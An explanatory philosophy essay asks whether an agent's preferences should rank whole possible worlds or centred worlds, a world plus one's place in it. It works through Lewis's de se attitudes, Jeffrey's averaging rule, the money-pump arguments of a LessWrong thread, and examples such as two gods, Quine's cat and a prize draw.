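# Should preferences be about whole worlds, or about a world together with one's place in it?

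## What is the difference between preferring a world and preferring a place in it?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It represents wants as preferences, which are comparisons of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", so a theory of preference needs an account of what X and Y can be. Economists commonly take them to be bundles of goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most philosophers take them to be propositions, which are claims about how things are.

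On the *worlds-only view*, an agent's preferences rank possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world gets one value, regardless of who the agent is in it or what time it is for them. On the rival *centred view*, preferences rank a world together with a place in it, so a single set of preferences can make one world good from Alice's place and bad from Bob's. This view goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), whose title uses Latin labels for attitudes towards a claim and attitudes towards oneself.

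### Worlds, events and utility

In *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, Mahtani (2017) considers whether to take driving lessons. She supposes a probability of 0.8 that she has natural ability and 0.2 that she lacks it. Being short of money but able to drive is worth 100 to her, being short of money and unable to drive is worth 0, and keeping the money without learning is worth 40. Lessons then have an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, while going without them gives her a certain 40, so on the usual rule of maximizing expected utility she should book the lessons.

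The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" to mean how much an agent wants an outcome, for whatever reason, which need not be pleasure or profit. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades gives that death a high utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries obey four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. They also proved that these preferences fix the agent's utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale, which are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature.

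"Short of money, but can drive" is a coarse description. It leaves out whether the driver enjoys driving, whether she later has an accident, and everything else she might care about. A *possible world* fills in every such detail, past and future, so it leaves open no question about how things go that could affect its value. Nobody could write one down, but the theory treats worlds as its most detailed descriptions. An *event* is a set of worlds. The event that it rains in Paris on 1 May 2030 is the set of all worlds in which it does. Lewis uses "proposition" in the same sense.

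Given a probability P and a utility U for each world w, the utility of an event E is an average over the worlds in it:

U(E) = Σ P(w | E) · U(w), summing over the worlds w in E.

Here P(w | E) is the probability of w on the supposition that E is true. In the textbook's example, a picnic may happen in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose for simplicity that each park is a single world, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and utilities 10, 6 and 2. Given the event "not Cedar Park", Alder has probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and Buckeye 0.75, so the event's utility is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. Weighting by the plain probabilities would have given 2.8, less than either park is worth, only because both parks are unlikely. The event that contains all three worlds, "the picnic happens somewhere", has utility 4. The textbook treats the utility of such a certainty as the neutral point, so the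 agent wants events with utility above it and does not want those below.

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision*, built the theory from the other end. He took propositions as the starting point, with no worlds underneath, and tied their utilities together with one averaging rule. For two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, and whose disjunction has a probability above zero,

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

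For the two nearer parks this gives (1 + 1.8)/0.4 = 7 again. A drawback of Jeffrey's approach, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function, whereas in the older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage they do.

Worlds still enter the account, however, because Jeffrey's rule makes the utility of a proposition depend on belief. If Alder becomes likelier relative to Buckeye, "not Cedar Park" becomes better news. To factor out that influence, Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, turns to maximally specific propositions, which leave nothing more to average over. The two views disagree about whether a proposition is maximally specific once it fixes everything that happens, or whether it must also fix which of the people involved is *me*.

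(A better-known quarrel in decision theory concerns how to revise one's probabilities on the supposition that one performs a certain act. It cuts across this one. *Supposition and Choice* gives a formula for expected value that is neutral between the two camps, and the formula is still a sum over worlds.)

### Words like "I" and "now"

An *indexical* is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Indexicals are hard to represent with sets of worlds, as an example from Ninan (2013), *Self-Location and Other-Location*, shows. Two people each believe "a bear is attacking me", and each curls up into a ball and keeps still. One of them is right, but the other has mistaken a man in a bear suit for a bear.

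Since the two beliefs contribute to the same behaviour in the same way, Lewis would assign them the same content. But that content is true for one believer and false for the other, even though both live in the same world. It cannot be a set of worlds, because a set of worlds would be true for both believers if it contained their world and false for both if it did not. Ninan's definition, following Lewis, instead uses the set of all triples (w, t, x) such that a bear is attacking the individual x at time t in world w. This set includes the triple for the first believer at that time but not the triple for the second.

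Each triple is a *centred world*, which is a world with a place in it picked out as its *centre*. Lewis compares impersonal knowledge of the world to a portable map without the dot marked "location of this map". Such a map shows the countryside accurately, including every railway and river, but it doesn't show its reader where she is standing. A possible world likewise already contains every person and every moment, so picking out a centre adds nothing to what happens in it.

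Sets of worlds are also too coarse in other ways. "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author" hold in exactly the same worlds, as Mahtani observes, yet a rational person might be sure of one and doubt the other. Lewis has a similar worry about arithmetic, since every true equation holds in every world, but he sets it aside as probably independent of his question. It does seem to be a separate problem, because someone who knew every identity and every theorem could still be unsure what time it was.

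### What counts as a centre

W. V. Quine, considering what a cat wants while a dog is chasing it, suggested marking the cat's place in a world by a point in space and time, the centre of gravity of its pineal gland. He did not adopt the theory in the end. Lewis noticed that this works only if two cats can never occupy the same place at once, and suggested designating an inhabitant of the world directly. Later philosophers have mostly read him as meaning a person plus a time, which is close to Ninan's triple.

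Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, shows that both proposals can fail to tell two places apart. His cases build on a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. In the first case, a conscious ghost occupies exactly the same location as Perry. "I am the messy shopper" is true of Perry and false of the ghost, but Quine's centre cannot separate them because they share all their coordinates. In the second case, there is no ghost, but an older Perry has travelled back in time to another aisle. Only the younger Perry is making the mess, but a centre consisting of a person and a time cannot separate the two, since they are the same person at the same time. Listing both the person and the coordinates does not solve the problem, because a time-travelling ghost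 could occupy the same location as its younger self.

Someone who thinks these exotic cases are impossible can keep the simpler definitions. Liao is inclined to treat centres as basic, and to use names, dates and coordinates as convenient labels for them.

For questions about choice, the most useful candidate for the centre is the *person-moment*, which is one agent at one time with its complete mental state at that time. A decision happens at a time, and an agent can know who it is without knowing what time it is. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 but not whether it is now 3:49. Lewis argues that the subject who fails to locate itself is a momentary slice of the man. If the insomniac's state of mind never changed, the same mental state would occur at two o'clock and again at three, so the centre has to be a particular occurrence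 of the state rather than the kind of state, which could fit several places at once.

The broadest candidate is any *subsystem* of the world, such as a person, an organ or a committee. Lewis even counts a world as an inhabitant of itself, because he thinks every world is part of itself. The choice between candidates makes little difference to what follows, provided that each c picks out one place.

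### The two views as functions

On the worlds-only view, an agent's preferences come from a function U(w), which assigns a number to each world w. The centred view replaces this with a function V(w,c), which assigns a number to each pair of a world w and a centre c in that world.

The first is a special case of the second. Suppose that V never distinguishes between places in the same world:

V(w,c) = V(w,c′) for every world w and every two centres c and c′ in w.

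If V(w,c) is the same for every centre c in a world w, that value can serve as U(w). Conversely, any U yields a V of this kind by the rule V(w,c) = U(w). On the centred view, one can therefore describe every agent that one can describe on the worlds-only view, plus some more. The dispute is over whether those extra agents have legitimate preferences.

The rest of the machinery hardly notices the change. Lewis asks what happens to decision theory when centred worlds replace worlds, and his answer is "very little". Probabilities now attach to pairs, and the value of a set X of centred worlds is again an average:

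V(X) = Σ P(w,c | X) · V(w,c), summing over the pairs (w,c) in X.

The worlds-only view requires V in this formula to be flat, but it leaves P free to range over centred worlds, since an agent can still be unsure where it is. The expected value of such an agent's situation is Σ P(w,c) · U(w). Because U ignores c, this sum depends only on the total probability of each world. News that changes only the agent's opinion about its place therefore leaves the sum unchanged, though it may matter a good deal to what the agent ought to do next. Robert Stalnaker makes a similar division for belief. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, he holds that centred worlds are needed to characterise a person's belief state, while the contents of the beliefs remain ordinary sets of worlds.

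In one respect, V covers less than U. People have preferences about outcomes in which they do not exist, and Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, argues that Lewis's theory misrepresents these preferences. U assigns a number to a world without the agent, as it does to any other world. V needs a centre, and such a world has no place for the agent to occupy. Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, raises a parallel problem for belief, since his belief that there is no world peace should count as true of some worlds in which he does not exist. Defenders of the centred view have to add something to handle these cases. The examples below are unaffected because everyone in them exists in every world.

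### Two people and one prize

Alice and Bob have entered a draw with a single prize. Alice gets the prize in world w₁, and Bob gets it in world w₂. Each world contains two centres, Alice's place and Bob's, so there are four centred worlds.

| Preference | Alice's place in w₁ | Bob's place in w₁ | Alice's place in w₂ | Bob's place in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds-only: "Alice gets the prize" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
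| Worlds-only: "Bob gets the prize" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Centred: "I get the prize" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers in the first two rows vary only between worlds, but those in the third also vary within a world, because w₁ is good for whoever is Alice in it and bad for whoever is Bob.

A selfish person can satisfy the worlds-only view, though readers often take it for a demand for altruism, as if ranking whole worlds meant ranking them impartially. The first row is an example. "Alice gets the prize" is an event, the set whose only member is w₁, and Alice may rank it above everything else out of greed. Impartiality between the two people would require U(w₁) = U(w₂), which compares different worlds, whereas the worlds-only view requires equality only between two places in the same world. Generous preferences can also be centred. Someone who wants "the other one gets the prize" has the values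 0, 1, 1, 0, which vary within each world as much as those in the selfish third row.

The worlds-only view also allows agents to disagree. Each agent has their own preferences, so Alice can have the first row while Bob has the second. They want opposite things, but both satisfy the view. It does rule out a single preference function that gives w₁ one value at Alice's place and another at Bob's.

### When the difference affects a choice

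If an agent is certain of its centre, an observer has almost no way to tell whether it prefers a world or a place in it. With c held fixed, V(w,c) becomes V(·,c), an ordinary ranking of worlds. In the third row of the table, fixing Alice's place gives w₁ a value of 1 and w₂ a value of 0, as in the first row, and fixing Bob's place gives the second row. An Alice who wants "I get the prize" and knows that she is Alice will buy the same tickets and accept the same bets as an Alice who wants "Alice gets the prize". This holds however unsure she is about which world she lives in, as long as she is sure of her place in it. Presumably this is why decision theorists could work for decades without asking which kind of preference agents have. For example, Mahtani's table has a box for "short of money, but can drive", and no reader needs to ask who can drive.

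A person may also be uncertain of their place in the world. Suppose a patient wakes with no memory in a hospital where Alice and Bob are the only patients, and the staff ask this patient to choose who gets the prize. From the few clues in the room, the patient assigns a probability of 0.3 to being Alice and 0.7 to being Bob. If the patient wants "I get the prize", choosing Alice has an expected value of 0.3 and choosing Bob 0.7, so the patient chooses Bob. A patient with the preferences in the first row chooses Alice, whatever the probabilities. Under this uncertainty, the patient's choice depends on V(·,Alice), V(·,Bob) and how likely each place is, so neither function alone can replace V.

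A defender of the worlds-only view may reply that this patient has an ordinary preference for worlds in which the person the staff ask gets the prize. That does describe an event, and it gives the right answer in this story because the staff ask only one person. If both patients had woken in identical rooms and been asked the same question, "the person the staff ask" would have described them both, and neither could have used it to work out which outcome to hope for.

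The views also differ when several agents share one function. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the centred function in the third row. In one sense they want the same thing, and Lewis's way of assigning contents supports this description, because it gives two people in the same state of mind the same desire. But they will still fight over the prize. If they shared the first row instead, they would have nothing to fight about, and Bob would help Alice to win. So whether two agents count as having the same preferences depends on which kind of function one uses to describe them.

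This can also happen with one person at different times. Suppose Alice has one day of leave, which she can take on Monday or Tuesday, and each morning she wants "I have today off" to be true. Her preferences are described by a single centred function that doesn't change overnight. Yet on Monday she wants to take the leave that day, and on Tuesday she will wish she had saved it.

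## Why hold that preferences should be about worlds alone?

A short argument for the worlds-only view appears in the comments on *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss decision theory. In the post, nostalgebraist (2025) asked what people mean when they draw an agent's preferences as arrows between states of the world. One commenter held that preferences are, strictly speaking, about possible worlds. Another replied that events would do equally well, provided the agent also has probabilities and utilities, and gave the averaging formula for an event's utility, U(E).

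A theorem supports that reply. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) use states that, unlike Savage's, include the consequences of what the agent does. They prove that if a ranking of events satisfies certain axioms, then it orders events by their conditional expected utility, for some probability and utility. But as with the rest of the machinery, the theorem doesn't obviously rule out using centred worlds as the states.

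A defender of the worlds-only view then added a restriction. Many propositions are events, but a sentence like "It's Friday" doesn't express one.

### Friday and the mail

The defender held that "It's Friday" does not express an event, but "When it's Friday, I try to check the mail" does. A possible world includes its whole history. A world much like ours contains many Fridays and many other days, so we can't sort such worlds into those where it is Friday and those where it isn't. We can sort them by Alice's habits, because a habit belongs to a whole stretch of history. In some worlds she tries to check the mail on Fridays, and in others she doesn't.

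*0th Person and 1st Person Logic* makes a similar distinction using a grid of four tiles. A snapshot of the grid counts as a world, and everyone reasoning inside that world should agree about what the snapshot shows. They needn't agree about "the tile I am standing on is dark", because the snapshot doesn't show who is speaking.

The commenter who had proposed events objected that both of the defender's examples contain indexicals. The sentence about the mail contains the word "I", and "It's Friday" is short for something like "It's currently Friday where I live". If indexicals stop one sentence from picking out a set of worlds, they should stop the other too. And if the defender may specify who "I" is in the sentence about the mail, the commenter may also specify a person and a time for "It's Friday".

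The defender agreed to fill in the indexicals and argued that the results still differ. Suppose Alice speaks on 3 May 2030, which is a Friday. Her sentence about the mail becomes "Alice tries to check the mail on Fridays", which is true in some worlds and false in others. "It's Friday" becomes "3 May 2030 is a Friday", which is true in every world. If she says it four days later, it becomes "7 May 2030 is a Friday", which is true in none. (A world that never adopted our calendar might be an exception, but someone wondering whether it's Friday is not wondering about the history of the calendar.) So "It's Friday" gives either the set of all worlds or the empty set. Neither is useful as an object of desire, because the set of all worlds is certain, which Jeffrey's theory treats as neutral, and the empty set has probability zero, so the formula leaves its utility undefined.

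I think the defender is right about dates, but filling in the date also discards what the speaker was trying to say. Perry gives the example of Jane, who says that a committee meeting starts at noon, sees on her watch that noon is a few seconds away, says that the meeting starts now, and dashes off. She seems to say the same thing both times, since "noon" and "now" refer to the same time, but only the remark with "now" explains why she runs.

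Someone who holds that preferences are about worlds alone can still say that many observations are indexical, meaning that they tell an agent where it is. A policy then converts these observations into an effect on the world. "Check the mail on Fridays" is such a policy. Alice must notice that it's Friday to follow it, but by following it she brings about a history in which she checks her mail every week, and that is an event. Likewise, Jane needs the belief "the meeting starts now" to get to the meeting, but her preference may simply be that Jane attends it.

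### Filling in a state of mind instead of a date

The critic next proposed filling in the context with a person-moment, understood as a complete mental state, instead of a person and a time. "It's Friday" had become trivial because anyone given the date can work out whether it is Friday. A real speaker may not know the date, but she does have her present state of mind, including all the evidence available to her. Under the new proposal, "It's Friday" picks out the worlds in which that mental state occurs on a Friday. This set includes some worlds but not others, because the same state of mind could have occurred on a Thursday.

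The critic also tried the proposal on other sentences. "I exist" comes out true in every world that contains the person-moment. "I'm hungry" depends only on the mental state, so it is either true in all of those worlds or false in all of them. The critic suspected that sentences like "I'm thinking of a rose" and "I'm not thinking of a rose" would need a third truth value in worlds without the person-moment, because both seem to presuppose that the speaker exists.

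*Stalnaker on self-location II* discusses a similar device, with an utterance in place of the mental state that the critic uses. Rudolf Lingens wrongly believes that he is another man, Gustav Lauben, and says "I am sad". The worlds that fit his beliefs are those in which Lauben produces this sentence and is sad. On this account, Lingens's words express a belief about whoever is producing the sentence, not the belief that Lingens is sad.

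The defender replied that the choice of person-moment is not part of a possible world. A world contains the person-moments of many people at many times, and a description of it doesn't specify which of them we are looking from. So whether it is Friday still depends on both the world and the person-moment.

This is true of the sentence before anyone names the mental state, but it doesn't refute the critic. Once the critic names a mental state m, "m occurs on a Friday" expresses an event like any other. The defender accepted that naming Alice makes the sentence about the mail express an event, and it is hard to see why naming m should be less acceptable.

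The critic's proposal does have a problem when m occurs more than once in the same world, as the insomniac's state of mind could. Suppose m occurs only on a Friday in w₁, only on a Thursday in w₂, and on both days in w₃. The proposal works well for w₁ and w₂. But a person in state m who was certain of being in w₃ could know everything that ever happens there and still wonder whether it was Friday. No set of worlds can represent what she is wondering about, so the defender's distinction still holds for cases like hers.

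None of this is about preference yet. Someone can agree that "It's Friday" is not an event and still want it to be Friday. A defender of the view that preferences should be about worlds alone needs a reason why wants should be restricted to events.

### From pointing to preferring

The defender gave that reason over several comments. It can be set out as four premises:

1. A world already contains all its subsystems, including every person at every moment.
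2. Pointing to one of these subsystems changes nothing in the world.
3. Decisions shape worlds.
4. Preference should vary only with what decisions can shape.

The conclusion is that preference should not vary between two centres in the same world, so V(w,c) = V(w,c′).

The claim that a world contains all its subsystems seems to follow from what a possible world is. To reject it, or the claim about pointing, one would have to think that even a complete history leaves something out. *Safely Believing* describes such a philosopher, Grover, who thinks that being present is a real feature of the world. Each moment has this feature in turn, as though a spotlight were passing down a street. For Grover, to believe that a noon meeting is happening now is to believe that the light is on noon. On his view, a history that lists every event in order still omits which moment is lit up, and "It's Friday"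 could report that fact. Defending centred preferences this way requires a large metaphysical commitment. It also covers only time, so Alice and Bob would need a second spotlight that picks out a person.

A supporter of the centred view doesn't need spotlights and can grant both claims. Adding a dot marked "you are here" to Lewis's map doesn't move any roads, but the distance from "here" to the coast depends on where the dot goes. Distance is a function of a map and a place on it, so it can vary while the map stays the same. V is likewise a function of a world and a place in it. The defender is right that the world stays the same when we look from Bob's place instead of Alice's, but it follows that the *value* stays the same only if value depends on the world alone, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

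The same inference would also rule out too many beliefs. Alice and Bob can live in the same world, yet only Alice would be right to believe "I am Alice". The defender accepts that observations can tell an agent where it is, and so accepts that what an agent should believe can depend on its place in the world. If preferences are different, the reason must lie in the two premises about decisions.

A decision settles which complete history is the actual one. Taken literally, the claim that decisions shape worlds is a little odd, since a complete history already includes every decision and cannot change. According to another comment on *a confusion about preference orderings*, preference compares the alternatives an agent might enact with each other, and no possible world contains two of them. When Alice decides whether to enter the prize draw, she changes how likely different worlds are, but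 she doesn't choose whether to be Alice or Bob.

That seems right for ordinary decisions. But the argument requires the stronger claim that decisions shape *only* worlds. Lewis would have denied this, because he thought that an agent can face alternatives within one world. Even if the stronger claim is true, the argument also requires the premise that preference should vary only with what decisions can shape. The argument depends mostly on this last premise, which is ambiguous.

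It might mean that my preferences should vary only with what *my* decisions can shape, which is far too strict. I can wish that a war had ended sooner or hope that a stranger abroad will recover, even if I can't affect either. The worlds-only view allows such preferences, since U may give different values to two worlds that differ only in the distant past.

Or it might mean that preferences should depend only on the *kind* of thing decisions settle, namely which world is actual. This reading allows wishes about wars and strangers. But it brings the premise very close to the conclusion, and someone who wants to be the prize-winner can fairly ask why the kind of thing decisions settle should limit the kind of thing people want.

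The defender ends with a milder claim, that the data for preference should cover what matters for determining a world, "but not necessarily" a world together with one of its person-moments. On this view, a theory of choice could possibly do without centres, and an agent who cares about its place may be making no mistake.

### Wishes that never affect a choice

One way to support the last premise without assuming the conclusion is to show that some centred preferences make no difference to what anyone does. Suppose Alice's values have a part that depends on the world and a separate part that depends only on her place:

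V(w,c) = U(w) + k(c).

Let k(c) be 1 if c is on a Friday and 0 otherwise, so that k represents a plain wish for it to be Friday. The expected value of an act a is then

Σ P(w,c | a) · V(w,c) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w) + Σ P(c | a) · k(c).

The last sum is the probability that it is Friday, given that she performs a. Alice can't make it Friday by choosing one act over another. As long as her acts also give her no evidence about the day, this probability is the same for all of them. If she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it's Friday, her wish adds 0.2 to every option and she chooses as she would have with U alone. A theory of choice can therefore leave the wish out, even though it may affect her mood.

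This supports the defender's claim about "It's Friday", but it doesn't extend to Alice and Bob's prize. Moving from Alice's place to Bob's lowers the value of "I get the prize" by 1 in w₁, where Alice wins, and raises it by 1 in w₂, where Bob wins. If the preference had the form U(w) + k(c), the change would be the same in both worlds. So the preference doesn't split into a part about the world and an idle part about one's place. It also affects choices, since it led the hospital patient who was unsure of being Alice or Bob to give the prize to Bob.

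The *independence axiom* of expected utility theory offers a different kind of support. If you prefer A to B, the axiom requires you to prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. The usual justification is that C can't make A better or worse, since you never get both. *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* raises the question of what happens if p instead represents uncertainty about where or when you are in the world.

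In that case the usual thought can fail, because A may happen in one place and C in another. Suppose two patients are in identical rooms, and neither knows which room is theirs. The second room will receive a left glove, and the first will receive either a left glove or a right one. Both patients slightly prefer left gloves. If only one of the two gloves were going to arrive, chosen by a coin toss, they should want the first room's glove to be a left one. But both gloves will arrive, so a patient who cares about what the two of them end up with should want one of each. The value of the right glove depends on what is in the other room, so one has to consider the whole world to judge it.

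This gives a good reason to evaluate worlds as wholes, but only to a patient who cares about the pair. A patient who cares only about the glove in their own hand can describe each outcome as "I get a left glove" or "I get a right glove". One of the replies in that discussion makes the general point that if outcomes already include who and where you are, they contain no uncertainty about your place. The independence axiom then applies to these centred outcomes as it did to the original ones, so the selfish patient isn't violating it.

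The defender supports the premise by arguing that several agents, or the moments and instances of one agent, can together shape the world they share. This reason doesn't assume the conclusion, but it works only if they must rank worlds alike to do so.

### Are complete histories too remote to prefer?

The argument so far assumes that people can have preferences about complete worlds. In the same thread, nostalgebraist doubted that decision theory studies such preferences. The doubt arose in a dispute about *money pumps*, sequences of trades that leave an agent with what it started with, minus some money.

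Gustafsson (2022) gives a standard case in *Money-Pump Arguments*. You prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. You start with A, trade it for C, and then trade C for B. Someone now offers you A back for a small fee, and since you prefer A to B, you pay. You have A again, but you have lost the fee. Gustafsson uses such cases to defend several axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity and independence.

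The post *a confusion about preference orderings* questions whether cycling through states is bad. If the states A, B and C include everything the agent cares about, an agent that returns to A has lost nothing. The cycle is harmful only if the states include money, so that the agent ends up in "A, but with less money". An agent that can plan ahead would foresee this and avoid it. On this view, the money pump works only against an agent that takes each attractive step without looking further ahead.

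Another commenter tested this with pizza. A customer prefers flavour B to A, C to B, and A to C, and has ordered A. The waiter offers to change the order for $1. If there will be only one offer, the customer pays $1 and gets B. If there will be two, the customer foresees that switching to B now would lead to switching to C later, so refuses the first offer and accepts the second, still paying only $1. But if the waiter will keep asking until the customer refuses, the customer keeps paying forever and never gets a pizza. In a milder version, the waiter rolls a die and makes an offer only after a six, rolling again after each change. A customer who always accepts then pays 1/6 + 1/36 + … = 1/5 of a dollar on average. So planning limits the customer's losses but doesn't always prevent them.

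The commenter who held that preferences are about complete histories gave a different explanation. An agent that happily pays to travel round A, B and C may like histories in which it does so. That taste is strange, but the agent's preferences among histories needn't be cyclic.

nostalgebraist wasn't persuaded. Money-pump arguments assume an agent that makes several choices in a row on the basis of preferences that stay put. If decision theory were about complete histories, people should have dismissed those arguments immediately as a misunderstanding, but many take them seriously. Besides, nobody outside science fiction ever chooses between two complete histories. Asked to do so, nostalgebraist would have to work out an answer from preferences about the particular events in each. And if any ranking of histories is permissible, including one that looks completely different from one moment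 to the next, the theory has hardly anything left to say.

The commenter answered that we can group histories coarsely. I don't care what state the universe was in five billion years ago, so I can treat all the histories in which I get $100 as one outcome. An ordinary decision then becomes a choice between probability distributions over large sets of histories, and nobody has to imagine a whole history to make it.

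In the commenter's example of a sequence of choices, someone prefers to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and so pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. This person keeps paying and returning to the same shirt, but is not being money-pumped, because each payment gets them the shirt they prefer for that day.

Now suppose that, on weekdays, the same person also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow. Since they still prefer red to green, their weekday preferences form a cycle. They hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. They exchange it for a yellow ticket, then a green one, and then pay $1 to get a red ticket again. If they care only about which colour they wear on which day and about having more money, the resulting history is worse by their own preferences than one in which they never traded. Here the money pump works on preferences about sets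 of histories, as long as the person doesn't care about the trades themselves.

I think this is a good answer to the worry about real choices. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* allows that a person might be unable to conceive of something as complex as a whole world, and holds that a world's value for a person normally comes from the valuable things in it. The worlds-only view can accept both points, because it constrains the final ranking of worlds, and people may build that ranking up from smaller things.

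The charge of emptiness is stronger. One commenter observed that an agent with preferences over all possible histories can technically do anything. Money pump arguments work only if we assume something about what the agent cares about, such as that it doesn't care about the trades themselves. The commenter with the shirts concedes that such assumptions are substantive. But they are reasonable for most people.

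This dispute is more closely related to the Friday example than it first seems. A history passes through state A at some times and not at others, so "the current state is A", like "It's Friday", is true at some places in a world and false at others. A preference for being in one state rather than another is therefore already a centred preference, with a time as its centre. The reply about shirts replaces "I wear red" with "I wear red next Monday", just as one would fill in the date in "It's Friday". Filling in the date left nothing to want, but specifying when the shirt is worn leaves an event that a person can want and bring about.

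But the money pump isn't a reason to prefer the worlds-only view to the centred view. On the centred view, V(w,c) takes a complete world as well as a centre, so complete histories are just as remote, and grouping them also helps. A person with cyclic centred preferences about next Monday's shirt would also trade their way back to the red ticket and end up a dollar poorer.

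## Do people want a place in the world as well as a kind of world?

People seem to have wants that depend on their place in the world all the time, whether or not they ought to. Lewis lists wanting to be healthy, wealthy and wise, wanting to visit Swindon, and wanting not to read admissions folders. Some inhabitants of our world visit Swindon and others never do, so "I visit Swindon", like "It's Friday", is not an event.

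A supporter of the worlds-only view could argue that anyone who wants to visit Swindon thereby wants some event, such as Lewis's visiting Swindon, and that a theory of preference needs only the event. Lewis anticipates this argument and replies with a case in which someone could acquire a new want even though there are no additional events to want.

### The two gods

Lewis imagines two gods who inhabit the same world. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they live in, so they know every proposition that is true there, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell where they are looking from.

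Now suppose that both gods find their world very good, and each wants that exact world and no other. He wants every proposition that is true in that world to be true and every other proposition to be false, but he doesn't care which god he is. If he came to want to be the one on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he did before without wanting any further proposition to be true.

Call the gods' world g, and let T and C be the places on the tallest and the coldest mountain. On the worlds-only view, the most selective preference available gives g a value of 1 and every other world 0. The indifferent god fits this description, with V(g,T) = V(g,C) = 1. If he comes to prefer the tallest mountain, V(g,T) might rise to 2 while V(g,C) stays at 1. U can't record this change, because it has only one number for g. (This assumes that swapping the two gods would not produce a different world,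 which some philosophers dispute.)

A defender of the worlds-only view can accept that the god has this longing but deny that it is the kind of preference that guides choice. Nobody can choose which god to be, so the longing, like a wish for it to be Friday, can't guide any choice.

Ordinary usage gives this reply some support. In *Careful What You Wish*, Lois Lane desires to become manager of the newspaper where she works, and it is natural to ask how she intends to do it. She might also wish that she could fly like Superman, or that she had asked Clark Kent out for coffee last week, but it would be odd to ask how she plans to bring those things about. By this standard, the god has a wish rather than a desire.

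But the gods are a poor test of what can guide a choice, because they have no choices left. A complete history includes every act, so a god who knows exactly which world is actual already knows everything both gods will ever do. His desire for that world to be actual therefore doesn't guide any choice either. If wants count as preferences only when some choice depends on them, he has no preference about worlds or about mountains.

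The defender may answer that a preference about worlds *could* guide a god who was less sure which world was his. It could, but so could the other want. Suppose the gods don't know how the future will go, and their eastern and western mountains are equally tall. One god, who thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he lives on the eastern mountain, can pile rock on either. He can't choose which god he is, but he can choose which god will have the tallest mountain. So if he wants to live on the tallest mountain, he will pile the rock in the east, for the same reason that the hospital patient gave the prize to Bob.

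Nobody can choose who to be, which rules out the bare wish to be one inhabitant of a fixed world instead of another. But most wants about oneself are wants to have some feature, and a person can often change who has that feature.

### The cat on the roof

Quine describes a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to get onto a roof. He first identifies what the cat wants with the class of worlds in which it is on the roof, and what it fears with the class of worlds in which the dog has it. He then imagines a world containing many cats, dogs and roofs like these. One of the cats is safe on a roof, and another is in a dog's jaws. Does this world belong to the wanted class or to the feared class?

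One difficulty is saying which animal in another world counts as *this* cat. Lewis uses *counterparts*, inhabitants of other worlds who resemble someone closely enough to stand in for them. Resemblance is vague, but he says that wouldn't worry him much, and that he would gladly save the worlds-only account this way if he thought it could work. A second difficulty is that a single world can contain both a safe cat and a caught cat, either of which might be the one in question. Centred worlds deal with this by pairing the world with a place in it. The cat wants the pair with the place on the roof and fears the pair with the place in the dog's jaws, and no pair is both wanted and feared.

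The cat can't choose which cat to be, just as a god can't choose which god to be. But the cat runs for the roof because it wants to be safe, so this want does guide a choice.

If there are two cats, Tom and Felix, the defender can instead say that Tom ranks worlds by whether Tom is safe and Felix ranks them by whether Felix is safe. Each ranking is an ordinary preference about worlds, and from each we can predict that the cat that has it will climb. The drawback is that Tom and Felix then want different things, even if their states of mind and behavior are exactly the same.

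Lewis would see this as a serious problem, because he thinks we say what someone believes or wants in order to describe the state of their head and explain what it causes. He would treat the cats like the two people who each believed a bear was attacking them. "I am safe on a roof" describes what Tom and Felix share, and helps explain why both climb.

How much this matters depends on what one uses preferences for. Wanting a single explanation of why chased cats climb is a good reason to use centred preferences. Tom's ranking of worlds is enough if one only wants to predict which outcome he will pick, as long as he can tell which cat he is. A real cat presumably doesn't know that it is called Tom, but it can feel which legs are its own.

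Quine ended up taking the objects of primitive attitudes to be classes of patterns of stimulation, and the objects of more sophisticated attitudes to be linguistic. Lewis objected that it is a mistake to give up so lightly on having the same kind of object for all attitudes, since beliefs and desires have to combine to produce behaviour.

### Relief that something is over

Lewis's next example concerns one person at different times. Lewis knows that on the following Wednesday evening he will finish with graduate admissions for the year, go home, sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" The phrase comes from a 1959 paper by the philosopher Arthur Prior, who argued that such a remark doesn't mean that something is over before a particular date. Prior was writing about what words can express, and Lewis adapts his point to what people want.

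By the fire on Wednesday evening, Lewis will think he has something he wanted all week. He will then have a place in time after the end of his admissions work, which he doesn't have before. It is hard to find an event that he could have wanted instead. The obvious candidate is that the work takes up certain days and not others, but he already knows this while he is reading the folders, and he is still discontented then, although his tastes are the same.

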